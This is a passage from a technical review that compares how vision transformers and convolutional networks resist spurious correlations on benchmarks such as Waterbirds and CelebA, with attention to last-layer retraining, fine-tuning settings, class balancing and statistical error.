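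Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's output for a complete image is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone, which fits this account. The simplified model of pretraining above has roughly the same form, with one term for the core feature and another for the spurious one. They also reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird was the misleading cue. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% with the birds removed, so the network had no fixed bias toward backgrounds over birds.

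### How last-layer retraining works

If the extractor is good and the weights are bad, the remedy is to replace the weights. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting (DFR). It has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the network on the biased training set with ERM. Then throw away the last layer and freeze the rest.
2. Run held-out images, normally the validation set, through the frozen extractor and save their feature vectors.
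3. Keep every image from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each other group. This gives 4 × 133 = 532 images for Waterbirds and 4 × 182 = 728 for CelebA.
4. Rescale the features to a common range and fit a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are ten fits, and use the average of their weights as the new last layer.

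With z for a feature vector and y for its label (+1 or −1), each fit and the final average are

$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1,\qquad \bar{w}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}w^{(k)}$$

In the balanced sample, half of the waterbirds are on land, so the background no longer predicts the label. The last term penalizes the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This penalty matters because a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, about four times the number of Waterbirds images available for the fit. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. Averaging fits also helps, mostly on CelebA, where a single fit gave about 85% and the average of three gave 88.6%.

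Retraining the last layer of the fine-tuned ResNet-50 raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted by each group's share of the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Some loss is expected because the background helps classify images like those in the training set.

The images in step 2 have to be new to the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on a balanced part of the training set instead, the score on CelebA was only 80.7%. It rose to 89.0% when they kept the minority group out of fine-tuning and used it only to refit the last layer. A network can produce different features for images it has already fitted than for new images from the same group, so a last layer refitted on the old images can work poorly on new ones.

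Retraining also removes much of the effect of the fine-tuning recipe. Across eight combinations of learning rate, weight penalty, batch size and augmentation, the ResNet-50's Waterbirds score ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before retraining and from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. The combination that scored best before retraining scored 89.5% afterward, in the lower half of the eight.

Izmailov and colleagues found the same with group DRO, a training method that minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. On Waterbirds, group DRO with early stopping scored 90.7%, and ERM scored 68.9%. After last-layer retraining, group DRO scored 89.9% and ERM scored 91.1%. Group DRO's lead of more than 20 points had come from the last layer, so an 8.8-point gap between two architectures could in principle come from there too.

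Last-layer retraining can only reweight features the extractor has already learned. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small ResNet from random weights on images that combined a simple digit with a photograph of a car or truck, where the photograph was the core feature. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could classify the photographs from the network's features with high accuracy. At 100%, it did about as well as a last layer on a network trained on digits alone, which got 61.4%. The networks in the digit test by Pinto and colleagues were pretrained, so some may still have had good features for the photograph that the last layer did not use.

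### The comparison of many architectures

Izmailov and colleagues used this method to compare the features of many networks. They trained 78 models on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA with blond hair as the label, and 40 each on FMOW and a chest X-ray dataset. FMOW contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, and its groups are world regions. In the X-ray dataset, the task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the spurious feature is a chest drain, which is used to treat it. The CNNs ranged from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt XLarge. The transformers included ViT, DeiT and versions of ViT pretrained without labels.

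ConvNeXt-Large nearly matched ViT-B on Waterbirds, scoring 88.9% to ViT-B's 89.3%, a difference of two or three birds out of 642. It had been trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1k, and it reached this score with ordinary fine-tuning, before any retraining of the last layer. Ghosal and Li got a much lower score from a smaller ConvNeXt.

After retraining, the same ConvNeXt Large scored 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. These scores are not fairly comparable with ViT-B's 89.3%, because ConvNeXt's last layer was retrained on hundreds of balanced images with group labels and ViT-B's was not. A fairer comparison is with a large DINOv2 transformer whose last layer was trained on balanced data, for which Rammohan and colleagues report 97.1% on Waterbirds.

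Izmailov and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between transformers and CNNs across the models they tested. On Waterbirds, CelebA and FMOW, a model's score after last-layer retraining rose almost linearly with its average accuracy on images like those in training. This suggests that a network that is better at recognizing images in general also has better core features, whether or not it uses attention.

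The comparison was somewhat unfair to the transformers because all models used the same fine-tuning settings, taken from earlier work with ResNet-50. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that these settings were poor for some of the ViTs. On Waterbirds, a large cluster of models scored about 20% before retraining, whatever their average accuracy. Retraining only partly corrects for poor fine-tuning, so the comparison could have missed a modest transformer advantage. Izmailov and colleagues also compared the two families by inspecting the plots and did not estimate the difference at equal pretraining and size.

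Worst-group accuracy followed average accuracy much less closely before retraining than after it. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet-1k had the best worst-group accuracy before retraining, at 51%, although its average accuracy was 95.45%, compared with 96.2% for ConvNeXt XLarge. After retraining, the models with the best average accuracy also had the best worst-group accuracy. The ResNet had evidently not learned more about hair, but its original last layer relied somewhat less on gender. Part of its lead may also be luck, since the test set has only 180 blond men. Ranking architectures by their CelebA scores without retraining can therefore favor a model because of its last layer or chance rather than its learned features.

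The X-rays did not follow the straight line because they include no healthy patients with a chest drain, so diagnosing illness from a drain is never wrong. Relying on the drain therefore does not necessarily hurt accuracy on the other images. The missing group also makes a balanced set of all four groups impossible, so Izmailov and colleagues fitted the new layer on all the validation images, which brought only small and irregular gains.

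ConvNeXt Small reached 50.6% on FMOW, above the previous best of 47.6%, but this result only partly reflects robustness to the correlation between regions and labels. The held-out images used for retraining come from the same later years as the test images, so retraining also adapts the network to newer images.

### Why two results on frozen features seem to conflict

To find out how much of this comes from pretraining alone, researchers train only a last layer on the pretrained features. Ghosal and Li did this with the networks from their main Waterbirds comparison, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and concluded that strong pretrained features are not enough for robustness. Izmailov and colleagues got 94% from a frozen ConvNeXt Large, also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and concluded nearly the opposite.

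The two groups fitted their last layers on different data. Ghosal and Li used the ordinary training set, with its 56 waterbirds on land, so theirs is a linear probe in the usual sense. Because the background predicts the label in that set, the probe can lower its training loss by using it, just as a fully fine-tuned network can. Izmailov and colleagues used balanced held-out images, in which the background doesn't predict the label. Ghosal and Li's test therefore measures how much a biased training set skews a linear layer, while Izmailov and colleagues' test measures how well the features describe birds.

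The probes also had very different numbers of features to work with.

| Frozen network | Features | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Test after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 80.3 | 68.3 | 89.3 |
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 39.3 | 35.9 | 85.5 |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 192 | 13.2 | 0.1 | 71.7 |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | 6,144 | 100 | 68.3 | 80.5 |
| BiT-M-R101x1 | 2,048 | 98.2 | 64.9 | 77.5 |
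| BiT-M-R50x1 | 2,048 | 98.0 | 62.1 | 75.1 |

ViT-B and BiT-M-R50x3 tie at 68.3%, but their classifiers fit the training data differently. A linear classifier with more features than images can fit almost any set of labels. BiT-M-R50x3 has 6,144 features for 4,795 training images, so its perfect training accuracy is nearly guaranteed, and it may have memorized the exceptions. ViT-B's probe has 768 features and misclassified 11 of the 56 waterbirds on land even in training. ViT-S's probe misclassified 34 of them. The small ViTs therefore score low partly because their classifiers have too few features to fit the exceptions, which is little evidence of how well those networks recognize birds.

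The number of features cannot fully explain the difference. The small DINOv2 transformer that Rammohan and colleagues probed has 384 features, the same as ViT-S, but scored 72.7%, about twice as high. Differences in pretraining and in how each team fitted its probe must account for the rest.

Researchers in two later studies fitted both kinds of last layer to the same frozen features, which is the cleanest way to see the effect of data balance. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) tested two CNNs and a DINOv2 transformer on Waterbirds. Rammohan and colleagues tested four sizes of DINOv2.

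| Frozen network | Study | Biased last layer | Balanced last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Darbinyan and colleagues | 60.2 | 82.9 |
| RegNetY | Darbinyan and colleagues | 83.5 | 94.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | Darbinyan and colleagues | 88.5 | 94.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | Rammohan and colleagues | 72.7 | 90.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | Rammohan and colleagues | 84.0 | 94.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | Rammohan and colleagues | 89.3 | 97.1 |
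| DINOv2 ViT-G | Rammohan and colleagues | 92.8 | 96.4 |

Training the last layer on balanced data improved every network, by 3.6 to 22.7 points, and helped the weaker ones most. It also narrowed the gap between transformers and convolutional networks. In the first study, the DINOv2 transformer's lead over RegNetY fell from 5 points with a biased last layer to half a point with a balanced one, well within the error.

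The two studies balanced their data differently. Rammohan and colleagues used equal group sizes, as in DFR. Darbinyan and colleagues divided the test set into five parts, fitted on four and tested on the fifth. They balanced backgrounds within each class, but landbirds still outnumbered waterbirds. They call the result an upper bound, but it applies only to their own fitting method, which puts no penalty on the weights. Kirichenko and colleagues used a penalty, equal groups and far fewer images, and got 88.7% from a frozen ResNet-50, almost 6 points above that bound. Even the two biased scores for DINOv2 ViT-B differ by 4.5 points, so the details of fitting a linear layer can matter about as much as the choice between two good networks.

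### What this implies for ViT-B's lead

With biased probes on frozen features, ViT-B did not beat BiT-M-R50x3, and the smaller ViTs did worse than every BiT. Fine-tuning raised ViT-B's score by 21 points and BiT-M-R50x3's by 12, so ViT-B's 8.8-point lead appeared during fine-tuning. As in the experiment with fewer counterexamples, the cause could be the architecture or a better fine-tuning recipe. The probe scores are also hard to compare because the models have different numbers of features.

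Nobody seems to have run the most direct test, which is to refit the last layers of the fine-tuned ViT-B and BiT-M-R50x3 on the same 532 balanced images. Izmailov and colleagues did not include BiT among their models. If refitting closed the gap between the two, BiT's features were already good enough. Any large gap that remained would have to come from the feature extractor, and so from architecture, pretraining or fine-tuning. The test would take a few minutes of computation and no further training of the networks below the last layer.

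Zero-shot classification also tests frozen features, with class descriptions in place of a trained last layer. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% on Waterbirds for a CLIP network with a ConvNeXt design, and Rammohan and colleagues report 46.9% for a CLIP ViT-L/14. These scores give no sign that the transformer's design makes it ignore backgrounds. The comparison is at most suggestive, because the networks differ in size and the wording of the descriptions can affect the scores.

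### Why Waterbirds is a weak test of feature learning

A network can do well on Waterbirds without learning its features from that dataset. The ConvNeXt Large that scored 94% when frozen scored 94.3% after fine-tuning on Waterbirds. The ConvNeXt Large that scored 97.2% had also been trained on ImageNet-1k. The bird classes in ImageNet-21k help explain the frozen network's score, but even a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k gets 88.7% when its last layer is retrained on balanced data.

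CelebA is different. Kirichenko and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 that was only pretrained with one trained only on the benchmark, from random weights. They trained a new last layer for each on balanced data.

| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, never fine-tuned | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| Trained on the benchmark only | 53.9 | 85.0 |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 92.9 | 88.3 |

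As in the earlier tests with random weights, pretraining matters much more for Waterbirds than for CelebA. The strongest frozen network on CelebA, ConvNeXt XLarge, reached 88.3%, and the best fine-tuned one reached 92.2%. Izmailov and colleagues also found that, for many models, gender became harder to read from the features during fine-tuning on CelebA. Fine-tuning on Waterbirds had no consistent effect on how easily the background could be read. Differences between architectures on Waterbirds may therefore reflect what the networks learned in pretraining more than how they learn from biased data.

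The position of the birds is another shortcut, since most of them are close to the center of the image. Rammohan and colleagues found that cropping every image to its middle third raised a biased probe's score from 72.7% to 78.7% on the small DINOv2 transformer and from 92.8% to 94.9% on the largest. A network that favors the center will look more robust on Waterbirds than it would on photographs with the subject near the edge.

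### Where the spurious information sits

The extractor keeps the spurious feature even when a good last layer does not use it. Darbinyan and colleagues tried to remove it by measuring how strongly each feature responded to pixels inside and outside the bird's outline, then fitting a biased probe on only the features most tied to the bird. This raised the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7% and RegNetY's from 83.5% to 88.0%. It did not help the DINOv2 transformer, because hardly any of its features responded mainly to the bird or mainly to the background.

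They then used group labels to train a linear map that separates the features into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background and a remainder. A probe on the bird part alone scored 78.7% for ResNet-50, 87.4% for RegNetY and 93.5% for DINOv2. So the transformer's features did contain separable information about bird and background, but it was spread over many features.

This is weak evidence for a general difference between CNNs and transformers, because it comes from only three networks, each with different pretraining. If the difference does hold more widely, it also affects last-layer retraining. The penalty in DFR drops individual features, which helps most when some of them respond mainly to the background. DFR could then favor CNNs slightly, so a small gap between retrained scores would not reliably show which network has the better features.

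A second limitation is that networks sometimes discard core information before the last layer, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They refitted a classifier on selected features from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. A low score after ordinary retraining therefore shows that the core feature is missing from the last layer's input, but the network may still have computed it earlier.

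Researchers can also intervene in the middle of a transformer. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes experiments with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an internal vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Switching off selected entries in one layer of CLIP raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 77.8% to 85.6%. If the worst group is the 180 blond men, that is 14 more correct answers. This was the best result among dozens of combinations of layer and autoencoder, so the typical gain is smaller. Still, information that hurt the worst group had reached the transformer's middle layers, and attention had not filtered it out.

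## How fine-tuning and model selection change the ranking

ViT-B pulled ahead of BiT-M-R50x3 only during fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning settings may account for part of its lead. One way to test this is to give every network the same search over settings and check whether the ranking changes.

### A shared search for eight networks

Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, ran such a search. They mainly study membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular image was in a network's training set. The attack needs many networks, each trained on a different random half of the data. For Waterbirds, each half contained only about 2,400 images, including 28 of waterbirds on land.

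The study compared four CNNs and four transformers with 20 to 30 million parameters, all pretrained on ImageNet-1k. For each network, it tested four learning rates (0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001) with three strengths of the penalty on large weights (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001), and kept the combination that did best on the validation set. The scores below are averages over 16 runs. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer ConvNeXt, and Hiera is a transformer that, like Swin, works in stages.

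| Network | Type | Learning rate | Passes through the data | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 0.001 | 100 | 34.4 | 42.7 |
| BiT-S | CNN | 0.0001 | 10 | 42.4 | not tested |
| ConvNeXt-T | CNN | 0.001 | 10 | 47.7 | not tested |
| ConvNeXtV2-T | CNN | 0.001 | 5 | 51.9 | 44.8 |
| Hiera-T | transformer | 0.0001 | 20 | 43.6 | not tested |
| ViT-S | transformer | 0.0001 | 10 | 43.7 | 43.0 |
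| DeiT-III-S | transformer | 0.0001 | 10 | 51.5 | not tested |
| Swin-T | transformer | 0.001 | 10 | 52.1 | 44.6 |

(The learning rates and passes are those for Waterbirds.)

On Waterbirds, the best CNN and the best transformer are 0.2 points apart, with an uncertainty of about 1.3 points on each score. Scores vary much more within each family, by 17.5 points among the CNNs and 8.5 among the transformers. The transformers' average is 3.6 points higher, but without ResNet-50, the oldest network in the table, the averages are 47.3 for the CNNs and 47.7 for the transformers.

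The four CelebA scores are within about two points of each other. The appendix lists gender as the CelebA label and hair color as the spurious feature, which reverses the usual task. This is probably a mistake, because ResNet-50's score is close to the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues got when predicting blond hair.

A shared search can still suit some networks better than others. On Waterbirds, four of the eight networks, three of them transformers, did best at 0.0001, the lowest learning rate in the search. An even lower rate might have improved them. On CelebA, both transformers again did best at the lowest rate, and neither CNN did. If the search disadvantaged either family, it was probably the transformers.

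Overfitting makes membership inference easier, so Zhang and colleagues also stopped training before the networks had fitted every image. In related runs, their ResNet-50 classified only 50.2% of its worst group correctly, even on the training images. In the 2022 comparison, by contrast, five of the six networks had fitted all the counterexamples. The scores from the shared search therefore depend on both how quickly a network learns the counterexamples and how well it generalizes from them.

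### Whether this contradicts the 2022 result

Zhang and colleagues present their result as a correction of Ghosal and Li, to whom they attribute the claim that transformers are more robust than CNNs. But the 2022 claim applied only to networks with large-scale pretraining, and the shared search included no such networks. With ImageNet-1k pretraining, Ghosal and colleagues had found CNNs ahead by at least 13 points on Waterbirds. The search contradicts that finding, but not the transformers' lead with ImageNet-21k pretraining.

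They also object that DeiT's pretraining used a complex recipe and BiT's did not. This is a fair objection to calling the comparison one of architectures, but their own search has the same problem because it equalizes only the fine-tuning. Each network keeps the pretraining recipe that produced its published weights.

Zhang and colleagues also report that their search improved DeiT-S by 4.7 points over the published value, which they say raises concerns about the earlier evaluation. That figure is correct only if the published value is the preprint's 46.7%, which is for the original DeiT-S. The search used DeiT-III-S, for which Ghosal and Li report 65.1% in the journal version, the one Zhang and colleagues cite. The search result is 13.6 points below that. Using half the training data and stopping early could easily explain a drop of that size, so we can infer little from the comparison about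 how well either study tuned its models.

The two studies have four networks in common, all with ImageNet-1k pretraining, and these are more informative.

| Network | Ghosal and Li | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III-S | 65.1 | 51.5 |
| BiT-S-R50x1 | 63.5 | 42.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 63.2 | 47.7 |
| Swin-T | 50.7 | 52.1 |

Swin-T comes last by 12.5 points in Ghosal and Li's study and first in the other, which used half the data and early stopping. The other three networks scored 14 to 21 points lower there, while Swin-T scored slightly higher. Extra training images are unlikely to have hurt Swin-T, so Ghosal and Li's settings probably suited it badly. They list a learning rate of 0.03 for ViTs. If they also used it for Swin-T, it was 30 times the rate selected in the shared search, although their large batches of 512 images also justify a higher rate.

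The earlier evidence that transformers gain more from large pretraining datasets came almost entirely from Swin. If poor fine-tuning lowered Swin's ImageNet-1k scores, some of its large gain did not come from the pretraining data.

### One design with two pretraining recipes

DeiT-III keeps the ViT design almost unchanged and mainly changes how DeiT pretrains it. With ImageNet-1k pretraining, switching from DeiT to DeiT-III raises the Waterbirds score from 44.6% to 69.6% for the base size and from 46.7% to 65.1% for the small size. Both gains are more than twice ViT-B's lead over BiT-M-R50x3.

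Some of the difference could come from fine-tuning, because Ghosal and Li may have changed their procedure between the preprint, which tested DeiT, and the journal version. But the shared search tuned ViT-S and DeiT-III-S in the same way, and DeiT-III-S scored 7.8 points higher, even though the two models have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining dataset. The pretraining recipe therefore has a sizable effect apart from fine-tuning, though perhaps a smaller one than the jump from DeiT to DeiT-III suggests.

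Replacing DeiT with DeiT-III is also enough to undo the preprint's reversal. With ImageNet-1k pretraining, all three DeiT-IIIs beat every BiT-S.

### Augmentation during fine-tuning

Ghosal and Li also varied the augmentation when fine-tuning DeiT-III-S and BiT-M-R50x1, two networks of similar size that were both pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Mixup blends two training images and their labels. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area. RandAugment applies randomly chosen distortions, such as rotations and color changes, and random erasing blanks out a rectangle.

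| Added augmentation | DeiT-III-S | BiT-M-R50x1 | Lead of DeiT-III-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default settings) | 76.2 | 75.1 | 1.1 |
| RandAugment | 81.2 | 78.7 | 2.5 |
| Mixup | 79.6 | 62.8 | 16.8 |
| CutMix | 77.6 | 40.8 | 36.8 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 76.6 | 52.1 | 24.5 |
| Random erasing | 72.5 | 75.9 | −3.4 |

The transformer leads by 37 points or trails by 3, depending on the data augmentation used in fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tuned both networks with CutMix, a common choice for transformers, could conclude that CNNs are very poor at resisting spurious correlations. With the default settings or RandAugment, the two networks score nearly the same.

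A plausible reason for CutMix's effect on BiT is that the bird fills only a small part of a Waterbirds image. A pasted rectangle will often contain water or forest but no bird, and the mixed image still gets part of the source image's label, so the network learns to use the background. Izmailov and colleagues similarly suggest that random erasing hurt their ResNet-50 because an erased block is more likely to cover the whole bird than the whole background.

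This explanation is incomplete, because CutMix slightly helped DeiT-III-S. Zhang and colleagues list Mixup and CutMix among the pretraining augmentations for transformers of this type, so DeiT-III-S may already have seen such images in pretraining. BiT's fine-tuning may also have been too short for it to adapt. The effect does not depend on the larger pretraining dataset, because CutMix also lowered the score of BiT-S-R50x1, the version pretrained on ImageNet-1k, from 63.6% to 20.7%.

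More augmentation also sometimes hurt DeiT-III-S. When Ghosal and Li combined Mixup, CutMix, color changes and RandAugment, it scored 74.8%, below the default. Halving the weight decay raised its score to 77.7%, and making it five times stronger lowered the score to 74.0%. Over all 15 configurations, the same pretrained network scored between 72.5% and 81.2%. That 8.7-point range is almost exactly ViT-B's lead over BiT-M-R50x3. The highest score is probably slightly inflated, because it is the best of 15 test scores and so partly due to luck.

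The penalty can also have opposite effects on the last layer and the features. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on CelebA with different penalty strengths. Using no penalty gave the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5 points below the best, but the highest after last-layer retraining.

### The settings behind the 8.8-point lead

Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned all six networks in the original comparison with the same type of optimizer and batches of 512 images, but most other settings differed between the families.

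| Network | Starting learning rate | Steps | Passes through Waterbirds | Image size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.03 | 2,000 | about 214 | 384×384 |
| ViT-S and ViT-Ti | 0.03 | 1,000 | about 107 | 384×384 |
| All three BiTs | 0.003 | 500 | about 53 | not stated |

ViT-B was trained for four times as many steps as any BiT model, with a starting learning rate ten times higher. This is easy to defend because the settings for each family largely follow its developers' advice, and Pinto and colleagues argue for comparing networks this way. But the developers chose those settings for ordinary accuracy, and improving worst-group accuracy can take longer training.

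In their preprint, Ghosal and colleagues tracked ViT-S during fine-tuning. Its average training loss was close to zero after 20 passes through the training data, but its loss on the minority groups kept falling until about 40. Average test accuracy stopped improving after about 30 passes, and minority-group accuracy after about 50. They conclude that longer fine-tuning helps ViTs on minority groups without causing overfitting.

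They published no such curve for BiT. If a BiT network needed as many passes as ViT-S, its 53 passes would have been barely enough, and with a learning rate ten times lower it could have needed more. But all three BiTs had fitted every training image by the end, so they were not obviously undertrained. Running BiT-M-R50x3 for 2,000 steps at several learning rates would show whether it was undertrained.

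The ViTs may also have had an advantage in image size, but it is impossible to tell without knowing the size for BiT.

### Two very different scores for ConvNeXt

ConvNeXt, the strongest modern CNN, scored 76.7% with ImageNet-21k pretraining in Ghosal and Li's study, 12.6 points below ViT-B. Izmailov and colleagues reported 88.9% for ConvNeXt with the same pretraining, nearly matching ViT-B, but they used the Large size and trained it further on ImageNet-1k, while Ghosal and Li used the Base size.

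Size probably explains only a few points of the 12-point gap. In Ghosal and Li's results, going from Tiny to Small added 4.6 points and from Small to Base 2.5, so another step up might add two or three. The extra ImageNet-1k training may add about as much. Izmailov and colleagues tested fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Larges with last-layer retraining, and the one with the extra training scored about 3 points higher. Together, size and extra training would explain about half the gap, although the training effect may be larger or smaller without last-layer retraining.

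The rest most likely comes from fine-tuning. Ghosal and Li list the learning rate and optimizer for their transformers and BiTs but not for ConvNeXt, so we can't compare the settings directly. But ConvNeXt's settings seem to have been poor. In their results, ConvNeXt-T scored 5.5 points below the similarly sized BiT-M-R50x1, despite its more modern design, while in the shared search it beat BiT-S by 5.4 points. Luck may also have raised the higher score somewhat, since Izmailov and colleagues picked this network from the 78 they had trained on Waterbirds.

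### Class balancing and training length

Comparisons of architectures usually don't correct for class imbalance. In the training sets, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1, and non-blond people outnumber blond people by 5.7 to 1. This imbalance can lower worst-group accuracy even when a network ignores the spurious feature. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tested how correcting the imbalance during training affects the result, and how that effect depends on training length.

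The study compared three methods for balancing the classes, none of which needs group labels. Subsetting discards random images from the larger class until the classes are equal. Upsampling keeps all the images but draws from the smaller class more often, and upweighting instead multiplies the loss on the smaller class. The study fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2, Swin and ResNet networks, all pretrained on ImageNet-1k, without early stopping, and trained on CelebA for about three times as many steps as usual.

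With upsampling or upweighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA collapsed during training and ended no higher than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfitted to the blond men. This is plausible because upsampling draws each blond person 5.7 times as often as each non-blond person, and only 1,387 of the blond people are men. Subsetting avoids the repetition and keeps every blond man. With subsetting, ConvNeXt-V2 Base reached 74.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with 51% for the best of the 78 networks that Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned on CelebA without balancing or last-layer retraining.

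Subsetting backfired on Waterbirds because the larger class, landbirds, has a small minority group of its own. Cutting the class by a factor of 3.3 reduces the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. LaBonte and colleagues got better results by discarding landbirds until the ratio was 2 to 1 and correcting the remaining imbalance with upsampling. This brought ConvNeXt-V2 Base to 81.1%, which is 4.4 points more than Ghosal and Li got from ConvNeXt-B with ImageNet-21k pretraining. The newer version of the network and its different pretraining method presumably account for part of the difference.

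Swin and ResNet showed the same pattern as ConvNeXt-V2. The choice of network changed the accuracies but usually not the ranking of the balancing methods, so there is no sign that balancing suits either transformers or CNNs better. However, two papers can report very different scores for the same network if they balance the classes differently or train for different lengths.

Whether larger networks do better also depends on balancing. With a suitable balancing method, worst-group accuracy rose with the size of ConvNeXt-V2 and Swin on both benchmarks. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, it stayed flat or fell. This could partly explain why Ghosal and Li, who used ERM without balancing, found that with ImageNet-1k pretraining the largest networks were not the best.

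### Choosing a model by validation worst-group accuracy

A fine-tuning run produces a series of networks, one after each pass through the data, and a search over settings produces many such runs. Researchers often choose among them by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. If f_t is the network from run and pass t, the rule is

$$t^{*} = \arg\max_{t}\; \min_{g \in G}\; \text{Acc}^{\text{val}}_{g}(f_t)$$

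Choosing the checkpoint with the highest worst-group validation accuracy uses group labels even when the training method does not, and it can change the result considerably. Izmailov and colleagues found that the last checkpoint from a group DRO run often did poorly, while the one chosen this way did well. Retraining the last layer removed most of the difference, so stopping at the right time seems to improve the last layer's weights more than the features. If one network in a comparison is selected this way and another is trained for a fixed number of steps, the first has an advantage unrelated to its architecture.

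The rule is also noisy, because the standard Waterbirds validation set has only 133 waterbirds on land. At 89% accuracy, the standard error is 2.7 points. If 12 settings, the number Zhang and colleagues tried per network, were equally good and had independent errors, the top scorer would be about 4.4 points above average on the validation set by chance. The real figure is lower because all 12 are scored on the same images, so their errors are not independent. The chosen network's test score is still a fair estimate, because the test images were not used to choose it. But the search may well have missed a better setting, and a different validation set could have led to a different choice.

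This step may not require group labels. LaBonte and colleagues also chose between balancing methods by worst-class accuracy, which requires only class labels. For ConvNeXt-V2, this led to the same choice as worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA.

### How large a gap has to be

The final scores have a sampling error too. For accuracy p on n images, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

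At 89% accuracy, the standard error is 1.2 points for the 642 waterbirds on land and 2.3 points for the 180 blond men in CelebA. For the blond men, it rises to 3.7 points at 45% accuracy, which is about what ordinary fine-tuning achieves.

When two networks take the same test, the error of their difference depends on how often they disagree. Let a be the number of images that only the first network gets right and b the number that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is (a − b)/n, and its standard error is approximately

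$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

ViT-B correctly classifies about 56 more test birds than BiT-M-R50x3, a lead of 8.8 points. The standard error of that lead is 1.1 points if BiT misclassifies every bird that ViT-B does, plus 56 more, and 2.0 points if their mistakes are unrelated. Either way, the lead is more than four standard errors, so the choice of test birds can't explain it. That choice could explain ViT-B's 0.4-point lead over ConvNeXt-Large.

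Averaging over many runs reduces the noise from training, but not the noise from a small test set. In the shared search on CelebA, ConvNeXtV2-T beat ResNet-50 by 2.1 points over 16 runs each, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that modern architectures handle the spurious correlation better than older ones. But the test set has only 180 photographs of blond men, so the lead amounts to about four photographs. It is probably real for these 180, but a different 180 could easily reverse it.

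## Results on other spurious-correlation tests

Waterbirds and CelebA each test one spurious cue, and both training sets contain some counterexamples. If transformers resist spurious features in general, they should also outperform convolutional networks when the cue is a texture or a watermark, when there are more than two classes, and when the training data has fewer counterexamples or none.

### Dogs on the wrong backgrounds

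To build the *Spawrious* test, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate photographs of four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) on six backgrounds (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). They discarded those in which a captioning model found no dog, which left about 152,000.

In the one-to-one versions, each breed has its own usual background. In one version, 97% of bulldog images in one part of the training data and 87% in the other show a jungle. The remaining images show a beach, which is equally common for all four breeds. In the test, every bulldog is on a mountain, a background that only dachshunds had in the training set.

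In the many-to-many versions, each pair of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds. In one version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches and in snow in the training images, and labradors and corgis only on mountains and in deserts. The test images swap the two pairs of backgrounds. In training, the background narrows the answer to two breeds, and the network has to look at the dog to choose between them. A network that relies on the background in this way gets every training image right and every test image wrong.

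Each kind comes in an easy, a medium and a hard version. These are the average test accuracies after ERM, where guessing would give 25%:

| Network | Pretraining | One-to-one | Many-to-many | All six versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.1 | 65.2 | 70.2 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 69.2 | 57.0 | 63.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-22k | 65.7 | 53.2 | 59.4 |

The ViT came last even though it was pretrained on the larger dataset, the condition under which Ghosal and colleagues had found transformers ahead. The extra data should have helped it, though perhaps less than on Waterbirds, because the smaller ImageNet already includes many dog breeds. If the published spreads are fractions, scores varied by one to nine points between runs, so the gap between two averages has an error of about two points. The 10.7-point gap to ResNet-50 is therefore clear, but the 3.7-point gap to the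 much smaller ResNet-18 is less certain.

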